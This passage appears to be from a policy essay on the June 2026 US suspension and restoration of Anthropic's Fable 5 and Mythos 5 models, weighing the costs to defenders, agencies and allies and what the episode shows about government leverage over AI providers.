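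Security researchers were among those who lost most. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Camille Stewart Gloster, a former American deputy national cyber director, expected the halt to cut short an early period of testing. More than a hundred technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, complaining that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". They had a commercial interest in getting the models back, and the reported parts of their letter give no figure for the damage.

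The government's own agencies also lost access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cited two anonymous sources about the loss of access at the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency. One thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions. The Economist's defence editor, citing an American official, wrote that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos altogether. But IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that some companies kept an earlier preview of the model. These accounts may all be true of different users, but it is unclear from them how much capability the government gave up.

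Some users were barely affected. In *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a software developer describes moving work to an older Anthropic model without any project stalling. That is unsurprising after six days of use, with similar models still available. A tax agency that had relied on one system for ten years could find switching much harder, so the mild effects in June are weak evidence about what happens when users depend heavily on a system.

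The government then reversed its order in less than three weeks. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 again (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026), including government agencies (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and by 1 July Fable 5 was widely available again. Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations that the government had approved (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026).

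The loss of service may have hastened this reversal. Organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure regained Mythos 5 before the general public regained Fable 5, as one would expect if officials worried about the harm from losing service. But the government may simply have trusted those organisations more.

The government may simply have withdrawn the order because Anthropic's changes satisfied officials. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic described its changes in *Redeploying Fable 5*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on 26 June that talks with Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The executives' letter was lobbying, so even if it worked,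 it would be evidence of instrumental power.

Anthropic reported receiving the order at 5:21 in the afternoon, so outsiders could date the withdrawal to the minute, but they knew much less about the reasons for it. The order was not public at first, and Anthropic complained that it gave no details of the security concern. It was also unclear which organisations had regained access on 26 June, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

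The rules that followed were no easier to see. In early August, the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for testing advanced models before release, but Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in October. In an earlier piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the order against Anthropic. He thought OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic.

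In June, the government put more pressure on the providers than they put on it. The United States could, within hours, stop an American company from serving its customers, but it has no comparable way to make foreign investors keep its bonds. No public price showed the cost of losing these models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

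Other governments were in a weaker position, because they could neither change the order nor bargain over it as Anthropic did. Axios reported that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. A second Axios article, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), concluded that others should not build their future on American AI. An allied country using Fable 5 to collect its taxes would have lost the system because of a dispute in Washington, regardless of how well the software worked or what the country's tax laws were.
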